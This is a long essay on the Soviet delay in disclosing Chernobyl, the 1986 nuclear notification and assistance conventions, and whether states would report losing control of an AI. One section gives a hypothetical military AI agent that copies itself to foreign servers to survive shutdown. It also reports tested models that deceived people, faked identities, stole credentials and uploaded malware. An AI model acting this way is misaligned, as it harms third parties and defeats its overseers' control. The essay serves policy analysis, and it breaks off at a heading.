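# Chernobyl's delayed disclosure, the nuclear accident conventions, and whether a state at war would report losing control of an AI

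## Accidents that cross borders and the duty to report them

A severe accident at a nuclear power plant can contaminate other countries. The government on whose territory it happens usually learns of it first, and may be the only one that knows for hours or days. After the explosion at the Chernobyl plant (Chornobyl in Ukrainian) on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public until Swedish monitors had found the fallout. Governments adopted two treaties within five months of the explosion. The Early Notification Convention obliges a state to report a nuclear accident that may affect another state, and the Assistance Convention sets out how states ask for, offer and receive help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna receives the reports and passes them on.

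A notification duty requires a state to tell other states, without being asked, about a dangerous event within its borders. Governments and researchers are now discussing whether there should be one for artificial intelligence (AI). States' record on reporting nuclear accidents is long enough to give some idea of whether they keep such a promise, in peace and in war.

### How fallout reaches another country

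When reactor fuel overheats and the barriers around it fail, radioactive gas and fine particles escape into the air. Wind carries them away and rain washes them to the ground. The fire at Chernobyl burned for about ten days. The long release and changing weather spread radioactivity across the northern hemisphere, mainly over Europe, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* (2022).

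A United Nations committee estimated in 1988 that the reactor had released 70 petabecquerels of caesium-137 (a petabecquerel is a million billion radioactive decays per second). According to figures in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*, 31 of the 70 fell in the Soviet Union, so on that estimate more than half landed elsewhere. About five per cent fell on Sweden, some 1,000 kilometres away. It fell in patches, as Kyiv Post's *The discovery* describes, and was heaviest where it rained.

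Most of the concern is about iodine-131 and caesium-137. Half of any amount of iodine-131 decays in eight days, so it does its damage early. Caesium-137 takes 30 years to decay by half, and according to GreenFacts, a website that summarises scientific assessments, it is still measurable in soils and some foods in many parts of Europe.

### What a few hours' warning is worth

Radioactive iodine harms people mainly through the thyroid, a gland in the neck that uses iodine to make hormones and absorbs the radioactive and stable forms equally readily. Taking a tablet of stable iodine beforehand fills the gland, so little radioactive iodine gets in. According to the World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines *Iodine Thyroid Blocking*, the best time to take a tablet is between 24 hours before exposure and two hours after it starts, though up to eight hours after is still reasonable. A tablet taken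 more than a day after exposure starts may do more harm than good, because it keeps radioactive iodine in the gland for longer. WHO rates the evidence for its recommendation as very low in quality, so the exact cut-offs are somewhat uncertain, but the useful window is clearly a matter of hours.

Children have the highest risk of thyroid cancer from radioactive iodine, and they drink more milk than adults. According to WHO, milk was one of the main sources of exposure after Chernobyl, and the authorities did not restrict it immediately.

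Under current IAEA guidance, issued after the 2011 Fukushima accident, a plant's shift supervisor should declare a general emergency within 15 minutes of detecting the fault and notify outside officials within 30. Those officials should start instructing the public within 45. People within 3 to 5 kilometres should take iodine and leave. Those within 15 to 30 kilometres should take iodine and stay indoors with the windows shut until they can leave safely. Farmers as far out as 100 to 300 kilometres should put grazing animals on covered feed, disconnect rainwater pipes and stop distributing local milk and produce. They should do this without waiting for measurements, because fallout lands too unevenly for monitoring teams to find every contaminated place. Some of this land may belong to another state, and the officials whom the supervisor should notify include foreign ones.

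A country 1,000 kilometres away has longer to prepare, and its most important measures are probably controls on milk and animal feed. But sixteen days after the release, three quarters of the iodine-131 has decayed and people have already drunk much of what was going to reach them, so controls introduced then prevent less exposure.

### The rules before 1986

In April 1986 no general treaty obliged the Soviet Union, or any other state, to pass on such a warning. The IAEA had existed since 1957 to promote civil nuclear energy and to check that states did not divert it to weapons. It could publish safety standards, but states were largely free to ignore them. In *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006), three IAEA lawyers, Johan Rautenbach, Wolfram Tonhauser and Anthony Wetherall, explain why. Binding international safety rules had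 long existed for ships and aircraft because they travel between countries, but governments regarded the safety of a power plant, which stays in place, as the business of the state where it stood.

The agency's part in emergency planning was minor until the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. In the 1960s its members had worked on a multilateral agreement on emergency assistance and given up. After Three Mile Island, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States jointly asked for a binding convention. The view that prevailed was that negotiating one would take time and that advisory guidelines should come first. (When governments did sit down to negotiate in 1986, they needed four months.)

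Few international rules on nuclear accidents were in force when the Chernobyl reactor exploded. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden had signed a mutual assistance agreement with the IAEA in 1963, and some neighbouring states had bilateral arrangements. Other states had only the IAEA's voluntary *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (INFCIRC/321, 1985), a template for neighbours who might wish to make an agreement. Experts and observers from 19 states, including the Soviet Union, took part in the meetings that produced the guidelines.

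The guidelines define a reportable event broadly, as one in which radioactive material might cross a border in amounts that matter for safety. Their practical trigger is much narrower. A state should notify a neighbour "forthwith" when the operator has alerted the authorities outside the plant and the plant's emergency planning zone extends over the border. Such zones reach tens of kilometres, and Sweden lay far outside any zone around Chernobyl, so an official who followed only the practical trigger would have had no instruction to notify Sweden. The drafters had in mind plants near borders, and their scheme was poorly suited to a release that crossed half a continent.

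Governments had withheld information about nuclear accidents before Chernobyl. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Soviet plutonium works near Kyshtym in the Urals, and the Soviet government did not admit it until 1989. The following month a reactor caught fire at Windscale in England. The British government disclosed the fire but withheld the full report of its inquiry for three decades. At the time, neither government had a duty to notify other countries.

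### Telling other states, warning the public, asking for help

Windscale also shows why "disclosure" is too loose a word for this subject. A government in this position must decide whether to notify other states, whether to warn its own people, and whether to ask for help, and it can do any one of these without the other two.

Governments notify each other of an accident and can keep the notice confidential. The 1985 IAEA guidelines advise states to name contact points that answer day and night, test the lines often and agree on a way to verify that a message is genuine. The message should identify the facility and give the time and nature of the accident, the character of the release, the weather, and the protective measures under way. The guidelines also call for both sides to keep what they exchange confidential. A state at war could therefore, in principle, warn an enemy government without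 telling the public.

Public warning is each government's responsibility at home, and the guidelines cover it under its own heading. They recommend that the states involved inform their populations simultaneously, as far as possible, and keep their advice consistent. They also suggest that a neighbour should not normally act earlier or more strictly than the state where the accident happened, which makes sense only if that state acts promptly, and nothing guarantees that it will. A government can evacuate a town without telling its neighbours, or brief its neighbours without warning its own citizens about contaminated milk.

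A state reveals the most about an accident when it asks for help. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984), a requesting state should describe the accident, its own capability and the support it lacks. Foreign specialists may then arrive with radiation detectors and aerial cameras. The guidelines limit this exposure by leaving the requesting state in overall control and asking helpers to coordinate with it before publishing anything about their assistance. They also state that no state has to request, accept or offer help. A government that would never let foreign teams near a damaged plant might still send a short warning that a plume is coming, so a refusal of help is weak evidence about whether it would notify other states.

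### What "loss of control" over AI means

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the meanings of "loss of control" across industries. They found that in the nuclear industry it can refer to a runaway chain reaction such as the one at Chernobyl, but that it has no settled meaning for AI. The two AI definitions with the broadest consensus differ on whether control can be regained.

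One definition of loss of control comes from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts. Its first edition, in January 2025, described AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), regaining control is instead "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the earlier wording.

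The other definition comes from the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can use to meet their legal obligations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It does not require the loss to be permanent. As Stix and colleagues read it, developers could have lost control of a model even if they regained it a week later.

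The strict definition is useful for planning against catastrophe, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts it because it reserves the emergency response for the gravest cases. It would work badly as the trigger for a duty to notify, because a government would owe its neighbours nothing until it had established that control was almost impossible to recover, and by then a warning would come too late to be useful. The 1985 nuclear guidelines avoided this problem by covering releases that might happen. The European wording is too broad. It could cover a model that ignores a stop command for a minute in a laboratory, and governments that received many such reports would soon stop reading them.

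A workable meaning between them is that an AI system acts outside its operators' control and they cannot readily regain it. This is close to the middle of the three grades that Stix and colleagues propose, which covers events that do great damage and are difficult, but possible, to contain. AI still has no equivalent of the instrument readings that a shift supervisor relies on to declare an emergency. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

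Losing control of an AI could harm other countries. For example, a defence ministry might run an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in foreign computer networks. The agent copies itself onto rented servers in two other countries, and when its operators switch off their own machines, the copies keep running and break into the systems of hospitals and power companies abroad. The ministry knows how the agent works and which passwords it has stolen, but the victims don't know who is attacking them. If the ministry warned them in the first hours, they could cancel the passwords and disconnect the servers, just as early warning of a nuclear accident lets farmers bring their cows indoors.

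The incidents of 2026 were far smaller. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), models being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute sent deceptive emails and created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The institute then helped GitHub clean up and notify the affected users. GitHub has users all over the world, so a test in one country can unintentionally reach people in another. In a separate case, three of Anthropic's models stole login credentials and uploaded malware to real code repositories after a misunderstanding left them with internet access, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic found these incidents only when it reviewed more than 141,000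 test runs, and that the earliest dated from April, about three months before the company disclosed them. The runs ended and the company still had its models, so this was not a loss of control in the sense above. But it does show that a duty to notify cannot help when a developer has not noticed the incident.

Whether anything worse will happen is disputed. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for it; for example, they could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. An October review written after the summer's incidents, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), still found only "weak plausibility" for such scenarios, though it recommended continued monitoring. A low probability is a weak argument against a duty to report. Severe reactor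 accidents are also rare, and the case for reporting them rests on the harm they can do to neighbouring countries.

If states agreed to report a loss of control over an AI system to one another, the harder question would be whether a state at war would tell its enemy, especially if the system belonged to its own armed forces and the enemy was the country in danger.

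## How the Soviet Union delayed disclosure of Chernobyl

The fourth reactor at Chernobyl exploded at 01:23 on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government first told the public at 21:00 on Monday 28 April, almost 68 hours later, in four sentences on the television news. Radioactive air had reached Sweden on Sunday. All times are local, and Moscow and Kyiv were two hours ahead of Sweden.

### What Moscow heard first

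The first account came from the plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, and reached Vladimir Dolgikh, the Communist Party secretary in charge of heavy industry and energy, by telephone during the night. Dolgikh later described it to Vitaly Vorotnikov, a member of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, who recorded it in *From the Diary of Vitaly I Vorotnikov* (1995). According to Vorotnikov, Bryukhanov had reported an explosion, a fire and casualties, but said that the fire was out and that the reactor had shut down, apparently undamaged. Dolgikh immediately told Mikhail Gorbachev, the party's general secretary, and Nikolai Ryzhkov, the prime minister. They appointed a commission under a deputy prime minister, Boris Shcherbina. Its first experts flew out at 09:00, but Shcherbina was in Siberia and did not reach Chernobyl until late that night.

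A written report from the energy ministry was just as reassuring. In *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS*, Makukhin (1986), the first deputy minister, told the party's Central Committee that the explosion had wrecked the roof and some wall panels. The surviving copy is marked secret and urgent and has Gorbachev's name handwritten on it. Makukhin said that firefighters had put out the fire by 03:30 and that staff were cooling the core. In fact the explosion had destroyed the core. He listed nine operators and 25 firefighters in hospital, but said that a health ministry directorate saw no need to evacuate anyone.

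Moscow received radiation figures that were far too low, partly because the plant's working meters could not register more than 1,000 microroentgens an hour. According to *Political Fallout* (2014), a study of the emergency response based on Ukrainian archives, officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, reported that limit to Moscow as if it were the level at the site. The true level was about 10,000 times higher. The officers also reported a maximum of 14 microroentgens an hour on Saturday morning in Pripyat, the town where the plant's workers lived, when parts of the town had hundreds of times as much.

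Moscow received a more accurate account during the night of 26–27 April, after members of the commission had seen the plant. Vorotnikov noted that the reactor was damaged after all and that radioactivity was rising sharply. The order to evacuate Pripyat followed on Sunday, and buses began to leave at about 14:00, more than 36 hours after the explosion. In *Some First-Priority Questions*, Serdyuk (1986), a Ukrainian health official, put the number of evacuees at 27,500 and estimated that about 20,000 more people had left separately. The government still announced nothing to the rest of the country or to other states.

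### How Sweden traced the fallout

The alarm at Forsmark, a nuclear power plant on the Swedish coast north of Stockholm, went off at about 07:00 on Monday. Christer Persson, a Swedish meteorologist who took part in the tracing that day, told Kyiv Post (2026) that it went off just before seven. An hourly log published by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy, gives the time as 09:00, but its times appear to be two hours ahead of Swedish time. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection wrote in its August report that the workers were leaving the plant, but Snihs (1986), in *Consequences in Sweden of the Chernobyl accident*, a paper from the same institute, wrote that they were arriving. Cliff Robinson, a chemist at the plant, had just eaten breakfast there when he set off the monitor. "I didn't discover it. I just happened to be there," he told Radio Sweden, according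 to Swedes in the States.

The managers assumed their own plant was leaking. They closed the site, sent several hundred people to a decontamination station, prepared to shut down one of the three reactors, and ordered oil-fired power stations to get ready to replace its electricity. By mid-afternoon they had cancelled all these measures.

SSI's *Chernobyl – its impact on Sweden* (1986) describes the events first-hand. The institute heard from Forsmark at about 10:00 and assembled its emergency group half an hour later. A research centre 200 kilometres down the coast then also reported abnormal radiation, as did Finland and Denmark. A leak at Forsmark was unlikely to explain all these reports.

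At 12:15 someone alerted the National Defence Research Institute, which ran a network of sensitive air filters to check compliance with nuclear test bans. Its scientists analysed a filter just taken from the Stockholm station and concluded from the proportions of different radioactive atoms that the source was a reactor.

Scientists can distinguish reactor fallout from bomb debris because the two contain many of the same radioactive atoms in different amounts. In a bomb, atoms split for only about a millionth of a second, so fresh debris is rich in products that decay quickly. In reactor fuel, atoms have been splitting for months or years, so most of the short-lived products have decayed while long-lived ones such as caesium-137 have built up. Caesium-134 is especially strong evidence of a reactor. Splitting atoms produces almost none of it directly. It forms when ordinary caesium in the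 fuel absorbs a neutron, which takes a long time in a working reactor, and a bomb leaves very little. Six weeks after the accident, the activity of caesium-134 in Swedish soil was about 0.6 times that of caesium-137.

To locate the reactor, meteorologists used recorded wind speeds and directions to trace the air over Stockholm that morning back hour by hour. The path led over Latvia and Lithuania to Belarus and Ukraine, which ruled out every Swedish plant and left five Soviet candidates, including Chernobyl. SSI had this result by about 13:00, only 45 minutes after the defence scientists had heard of the problem. Persson had made a similar calculation on his own initiative and, unable to get through by telephone, faxed it to SSI. That afternoon the air force flew filters along the Baltic coast, partly to rule out the remote possibility that a satellite carrying a reactor had fallen out of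 orbit.

Sweden could have known earlier. SSI had 25 stations that recorded radiation continuously, and at some of them the level had begun to rise on Sunday. But staff started to collect the stations' data systematically only on Monday, after Forsmark called.

### The Politburo on 28 April

While the Swedes were looking for their leak, the Politburo met in emergency session. The working record is available in English as the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986) and in Russian as the Gorbachev Foundation's *Внеочередное заседание Политбюро ЦК КПСС* (1986). Both are dated 28 April, as are separate notes by Vadim Medvedev, a party secretary, in the collection *Политбюро* ("Politburo"). In The Moscow Times' *Chernobyl's Dirty Secrets*, the journalist Alla Yaroshinskaya, who copied many of the secret Chernobyl files in 1991, dated the first Politburo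 discussion to 29 April, the day a smaller Politburo group for managing the disaster first met.

Dolgikh opened by reporting that one man was dead, another was missing, 130 people had radiation injuries and a reactor had been lost. He said the radioactive cloud had spread 60 kilometres. Ryzhkov corrected him, saying it had reached Vilnius, in Lithuania, the day before. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, thought it was moving south and west.

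Then Gorbachev asked what to do about information. Dolgikh replied that they had to finish containing the source of the radiation first. Gorbachev disagreed: "We should issue a statement quickly, we must not delay." Yegor Ligachev, the party's second-ranking official, and Alexander Yakovlev, who oversaw propaganda, also wanted to act quickly. Heydar Aliev, a deputy prime minister, and Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, favored informing people too. Andrei Gromyko, the longtime foreign minister who had become the formal head of state, wanted wording that would not cause excessive anxiety or panic. Anatoly Dobrynin, who had been ambassador in Washington until that spring, pointed out that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway.

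Dobrynin expected the United States to notice the accident, but Sweden noticed first. A CIA memorandum summarised in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) shows that the agency learned of the accident on 28 April, first from Sweden and then from the Soviet announcement.

Nobody in the record suggests telling the countries downwind. Gromyko came closest when he proposed giving special information to "our friends", the socialist states, because they bought Soviet reactors. Gorbachev answered that the Soviet public came first. The session ended with a decision to prepare and publish a press announcement.

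The timing casts some doubt on the common assumption that Sweden forced the Soviet Union to admit the accident. Dolgikh quoted readings from 09:00 that morning, so the Politburo session began after 09:00 in Moscow, which was 07:00 at Forsmark. The Swedes did not suspect the Soviet Union until about 15:00 Moscow time. If the Politburo met in the morning, as seems likely, it decided to publish something before any Swedish diplomat had asked. No one at the meeting mentioned Sweden. The Swedish inquiries may still have determined when the statement came out, or whether it came out that day at all.

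Swedish diplomats in Moscow spent the afternoon telephoning Soviet agencies. *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant* (Schmemann, 1986) reports that one of them said he had called the state committee for atomic energy, the ministry of electric power and the committee for nuclear safety, and that all three had said they had no explanation for the radiation. In Norrköping, Persson began to doubt his calculation and to fear he had caused a political crisis with a superpower.

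The statement that the announcer read at 21:00 named the plant and reported that a reactor was damaged, that measures were being taken to deal with the consequences, that the people affected were receiving aid and that there was a government commission. It gave no date for the accident and did not mention radiation. Had it been sent to neighbouring countries as a notice, it would still have fallen far short of the IAEA's voluntary guidelines of 1985. TASS, the state news agency, then issued a dispatch on nuclear mishaps in the United States. TASS also called Chernobyl the first accident of its kind in the Soviet Union, ignoring the Kyshtym explosion of 1957.

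A teacher in Kyiv told Christensen (1986, *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*) that most people there had known nothing until the television news. The US government had apparently received no diplomatic notice. Birgitta Dahl, Sweden's energy minister, complained that whoever was responsible had ignored international agreements on warning, but no general treaty yet required a warning.

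### From the second statement to the Vienna report

On Tuesday 29 April the Soviet Union asked for foreign help before telling anyone what was wrong. Its embassy in Stockholm asked the Swedish nuclear authorities how to fight a fire in a graphite reactor core, according to diplomats cited in a news agency report in the Otago Daily Times. A Soviet diplomat called the accident the worst in nuclear history, according to UPI's *Soviets ask Swedish help in extinguishing reactor fire* (1986). The Swedish ambassador in Moscow had handed over a long list of technical questions and got no answers, American diplomats reported in cables collected in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Accident* (1986). The Soviet foreign ministry closed Kyiv to diplomats and journalists, but the state tourist agency told the Americans that it did not consider the city dangerous and was still taking visitors there.

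The leaders had met again at 10:30 that morning. Vorotnikov's *Politburo Session Notes* (1986) treats this as a Politburo session and Medvedev's notes list it as a meeting in Gorbachev's office, but what was said is not in doubt. Dolgikh described the situation as catastrophic, with the reactor practically destroyed, the fuel getting hotter and the cloud spreading. According to Medvedev's notes, Gorbachev called for honesty and balance in dealing with the population and for a document addressed to international opinion. That evening's television news carried a second official statement, which admitted two deaths, the destruction of part of the reactor building and the evacuation of four settlements, and described the radiation as "stabilized".

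Radiation in Kyiv began to rise sharply on 30 April. The May Day parade went ahead the next day, with crowds outdoors. Valentina Shevchenko, who then headed the presidium of the Ukrainian parliament, said in 2011 that Moscow had insisted on the parade. But according to *Political Fallout*, she has contradicted herself on this, so it remains uncertain who gave the order.

In the first week of May the government released more detail and attacked its critics. Radio Moscow called the damage to the reactor insignificant and TASS accused officials in Washington of whipping up hysteria, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets*. The government also invited Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, to come and hear what had happened. A circular of 8 May instructed party propagandists to tell people that the authorities were informing the population promptly and fully, and to destroy the circular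 after reading it.

Gorbachev first addressed the country about the accident on television on 14 May, 18 days after the explosion. He said that as soon as the government had reliable information, it had shared it at home and, through diplomatic channels, with foreign governments. He accused Western politicians and media of a campaign of lies. He also proposed an international system of prompt notification, which states turned into a convention that September. His claim about diplomatic channels is hard to reconcile with the replies of the three Soviet agencies that had told a Swedish diplomat they knew nothing.

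In the last week of August, a delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov presented the full technical account at an IAEA meeting in Vienna. The report ran to several hundred pages, and the delegation answered questions for days. Western experts, who had expected much less, were impressed. The report put most of the blame on the operators. The leadership had known since 3 July that this explanation was incomplete, because Shcherbina had told the Politburo that reactors of this type were potentially dangerous by design. At the same session, according to the notes in *Политбюро*, the energy minister, Anatoly Mayorets, warned that foreigners had already modelled the accident, and asked whether the Soviet side was going to lie to the IAEA. In 1992 an IAEA advisory group revised its own earlier account of the causes and gave the design much more weight.

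### Concealment or bad information?

The two common explanations for the delay are that Soviet leaders deliberately hid the accident and that the plant and the ministries misinformed them about it. The documents support each explanation for a different part of the delay.

The leaders were badly informed on Saturday 26 April. Gorbachev said so later, when he had an obvious interest in blaming people below him. At the July session he asked Mayorets why he had passed on such incompetent information, and complained that officials had kept everything about nuclear power secret from the Central Committee. But the reports of 26 April, written before anyone needed an excuse, support his account. If the fire was out and the reactor intact, it was reasonable to send a commission and wait for its findings.

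Even so, the first reports described an explosion in a reactor building and 34 people in hospital. These reports explain why nobody in Moscow was alarmed, but a government in the habit of disclosing accidents would have disclosed this one. During the night of 26–27 April, Moscow learned that the reactor was damaged and could no longer use the first reports as an excuse, but it made no public statement for some forty more hours.

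By Monday at least some officials were concealing what they knew. The ministry of electric power told the Swedish diplomat it had no explanation, two days after its first deputy minister signed the report to the Central Committee. The person who answered the phone may have been telling the truth, since Chebrikov told the Politburo that only a small circle of people knew about the accident.

The evidence against the leaders themselves is strongest for Tuesday. That morning they heard that the situation was catastrophic and radiation was extremely high, and that evening their government told the public that radiation had stabilised. Bad information cannot explain that statement. On 5 June Gorbachev told the Politburo that he wanted allied leaders to hear everything frankly, "not what our newspapers are writing for now", which suggests that he knew the press was not being frank.

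The Politburo's discussion on 28 April does not fit well with deliberate concealment. No one argued for hiding the accident, and the general secretary and the head of the KGB both supported an announcement. According to *Political Fallout*, the party and the KGB feared the threat to their legitimacy more than the threat to public health, while the civil defence organisation urged the authorities to warn people and move them to safety. That may well describe officials in Ukraine in the first two days, but the disagreement in the Politburo was narrower. Dolgikh wanted to control the accident before talking about it, and Gromyko wanted to avoid panic. These concerns could have led to an undated, four-sentence announcement without either man intending a cover-up. However, the record is a working copy, and the leaders may have said other things elsewhere.

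The Cold War also gave Soviet leaders a reason to say little. In July, Ligachev was pleased that they had shown the world they could cope alone and had prevented panic. In his view, the West had wanted to use the accident to discredit the Soviet leadership. Officials who think this way will believe that warning other countries helps their opponents.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the Soviet failure to tell neighbouring countries. Ryzhkov knew on Monday that the cloud had been over Vilnius, about 300 kilometres from the Baltic coast, and he mentioned it only to correct a figure. Perhaps the leaders privately considered warning other countries and decided against it. It seems at least as likely that the idea did not occur to them, since no treaty required a warning and no official was responsible for sending one.

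### What the delay cost

People in Pripyat spent Saturday and much of Sunday outdoors near a burning reactor. Gorbachev told the Politburo in July that weddings had taken place nearby the day after the explosion and that children had played in the streets. The accident's best-established harm to the general public is thyroid cancer in people who were children at the time, mostly from radioactive iodine in milk. In 2018 the United Nations committee on the effects of radiation, UNSCEAR, reported about 19,000 cases registered between 1991 and 2015 in Belarus, Ukraine and the most affected parts of Russia among people who had been under 18 in 1986. It attributed roughly a quarter of them to radiation, with a wide margin of error. Most patients with this cancer survive.

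Nobody knows how many of these cases a prompt warning would have prevented, but the number is probably large, because milk is easy to avoid for a few weeks if people know they should. In Sweden, SSI kept cows indoors where the grass was too contaminated, and the higher iodine readings in dairy milk were about a tenth of the permitted level. Poland, relying on its own measurements, began giving stable iodine to children on the evening of 29 April and reached more than ten million of them within days. In the Soviet Union, about 17 per cent of the 160,000 children under seven in the area with the most iodine received thyroid doses above 100 rem, according to figures from the deputy prosecutor-general that Yaroshinskaya quotes in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019). Such a dose raises a small child's risk of cancer many times over, although Yaroshinskaya is wrong to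 write that it guarantees cancer.

Other claims about the delay are weaker. Yaroshinskaya notes that the number of people in hospital passed 10,000 on 12 May and then fell, and she links the fall to the health ministry's decision on 8 May to raise the permitted radiation dose tenfold. The documents confirm the decision and the numbers, but not that the decision caused the fall. No one has shown how marching in the May Day parade affected people's health. Estimates of total deaths range from the 4,000 that a 2005 United Nations study predicted among clean-up workers and evacuees to the 200,000 that Greenpeace claimed for 1990 to 2004. These estimates cover the whole accident, and most of the deaths would have happened however quickly Moscow had disclosed it.

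The delay did little harm to health in Sweden. A warning on Sunday would have arrived before most of the caesium, which fell with rain over eastern Sweden on Monday and farther north until Wednesday (Persson, Rodhe and De Geer, *The Chernobyl accident*, 1986). It would have spared Forsmark a false alarm and given farmers an extra day. But SSI never considered iodine tablets necessary, and in the south, where grazing had only just begun, there was still time to bring the cows in. The sociologist Rolf Lidskog, writing in Kyiv Post, estimates around 300 extra cancers in Sweden over several decades, while SSI's *Kärnkraftsolyckan i Tjernobyl* (2001) expected no measurable increase. The two estimates are compatible, because 300 cases would be too few to detect among the many thousands of cancers that Swedes develop every year. The fallout would cause these cancers, and an earlier warning could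 not have stopped it. The lasting costs were economic. Swedish authorities had to discard three quarters of the reindeer meat produced in 1986, and an earlier warning would not have saved that either.

The Soviet government also lost credibility. On 29 April, UPI reported more than 2,000 deaths, based on a single source in Kyiv. American diplomats could not check the figure, and many Soviet citizens believed it. Moscow announced two deaths, which was correct for the first day, but the entire American intelligence community found that figure preposterous, according to a memorandum in the National Security Archive collection.

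### France

The French government played down the fallout even though it was not responsible for the accident and had no Soviet-style censorship. The cloud reached France at the end of April. Pierre Pellerin, who headed the state radiation protection service responsible for monitoring (the SCPRI), reported a slight rise in radioactivity and insisted that it did not threaten public health. The service published averages for large regions, which hid the places where rain had deposited far more, including parts of Corsica and Alsace. On 6 May the agriculture ministry announced that France was far enough away to have escaped the fallout entirely. West German authorities were restricting milk and leafy vegetables at the time.

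Pellerin presented higher readings on television on 10 May, and within days newspapers were accusing the government of lying. He never said that the cloud had stopped at the border, and he won libel cases over the claim, but the French still remember officials saying it. Pellerin did not keep his readings secret as the Soviet authorities did, but people who wanted to know in the first days of May whether to buy local milk could not find out from what the French authorities had published.

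French doses were much lower than those around Chernobyl, and Pellerin may have been right that they called for no emergency measures. Thyroid patients brought a criminal complaint in 2001. A Paris court dismissed the case in 2011, and France's highest court upheld the decision in 2012 because scientific knowledge was not sufficient to establish that the fallout had caused the patients' illnesses. France had no accident of its own to hide, but it got about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, and its officials, like Gromyko, were worried about alarming people.

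## What the two 1986 conventions require

Gorbachev proposed an international system of prompt notification on 14 May 1986, and the next day Austria's chancellor called for two conventions, one on early notification and one on assistance. On 21 May the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to convene a drafting group. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on both texts by 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's General Conference, in which every member state has a seat, adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

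### Why the drafting took less than four weeks

Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, told the conference that an organisation with worldwide membership rarely prepared two conventions in so short a time, according to the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987). The work went quickly partly because much of the content already existed in the agency's voluntary guidelines. The Assistance Convention repeats the 1984 guidelines on who directs the help and what helpers may publish. The Early Notification Convention keeps the permanent contact points of the 1985 guidelines and most of their list of facts to report.

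The Soviet Union also wanted a treaty. It applied both conventions provisionally from the day it signed them, and it ratified the Early Notification Convention on 23 December 1986, two months before Sweden and well ahead of the other nuclear-weapon states. The notification treaty would have been worth little without the Soviet Union, which had just failed to notify other countries of the Chernobyl accident. Perhaps Soviet leaders saw a way to recover some of the credibility they had lost in April without giving up much.

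The newsletter theoptionspace, which looks at whether disasters lead to treaties, gives most of the credit to the IAEA. The agency had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers on staff, and the Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to persuade Cold War opponents to attend a conference called by the other side. By comparison, negotiations on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lasted nine years. This explanation is probably right but incomplete, because the same agency had failed to produce an assistance treaty in the 1960s and had settled for guidelines after Three Mile Island.

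Public opinion had changed by 1986. Italy's expert told the drafting group that his government would find it hard to go on developing nuclear power without public support. The American expert said it would be irresponsible not to compromise on texts that the public urgently wanted. Governments with nuclear industries needed a quick agreement, which was possible if it required little of them.

### The dispute over nuclear weapons

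On the evening before the last day, the group still had not agreed which accidents states should have to report. Many delegations wanted the duty to include accidents with nuclear weapons. The United States wanted it to cover reactors and fuel plants, whatever their location or use, but nothing connected with weapons. Until that day, its expert had instructions to oppose even an implicit reference to weapons. He cited national security and argued that weapon accidents and tests were too small a public health hazard to need detailed rules.

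On the last morning, several experts, including Iran's, asked the Dutch chairman, Ambassador van Gorkom, to try once more. He consulted the nuclear-weapon states and came back with one extra sentence, which became Article 3 and allows states to notify others of accidents the convention does not cover. The United States accepted it, calling it a major concession. Sweden's expert said he could accept the lack of an obligation "only with the greatest reluctance".

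France's expert would have preferred the convention to cover every nuclear accident. But he also said his government believed states implicitly kept the right to withhold information if disclosing it might endanger their national security. The convention contains no such exception, and France did not repeat the claim in its formal declarations when it signed and ratified. Still, a government that wanted to stay silent in wartime could cite France's statement in the drafting group.

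### Who has joined

Each convention needed the consent of three states to enter into force. Denmark, Norway and Czechoslovakia consented to the Early Notification Convention by signature alone, so it took effect on 27 October 1986 (*Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, Dutch government treaty database, Overheid.nl). The Assistance Convention took effect on 26 February 1987.

The Early Notification Convention has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. They are 132 states and four international organisations, including the World Health Organization. The parties include 31 countries with operating nuclear power plants and eight of the nine countries with nuclear weapons. The ninth, North Korea, signed in 1986 and said it would apply the convention provisionally, but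 has never ratified it.

### What a state must report, and to whom

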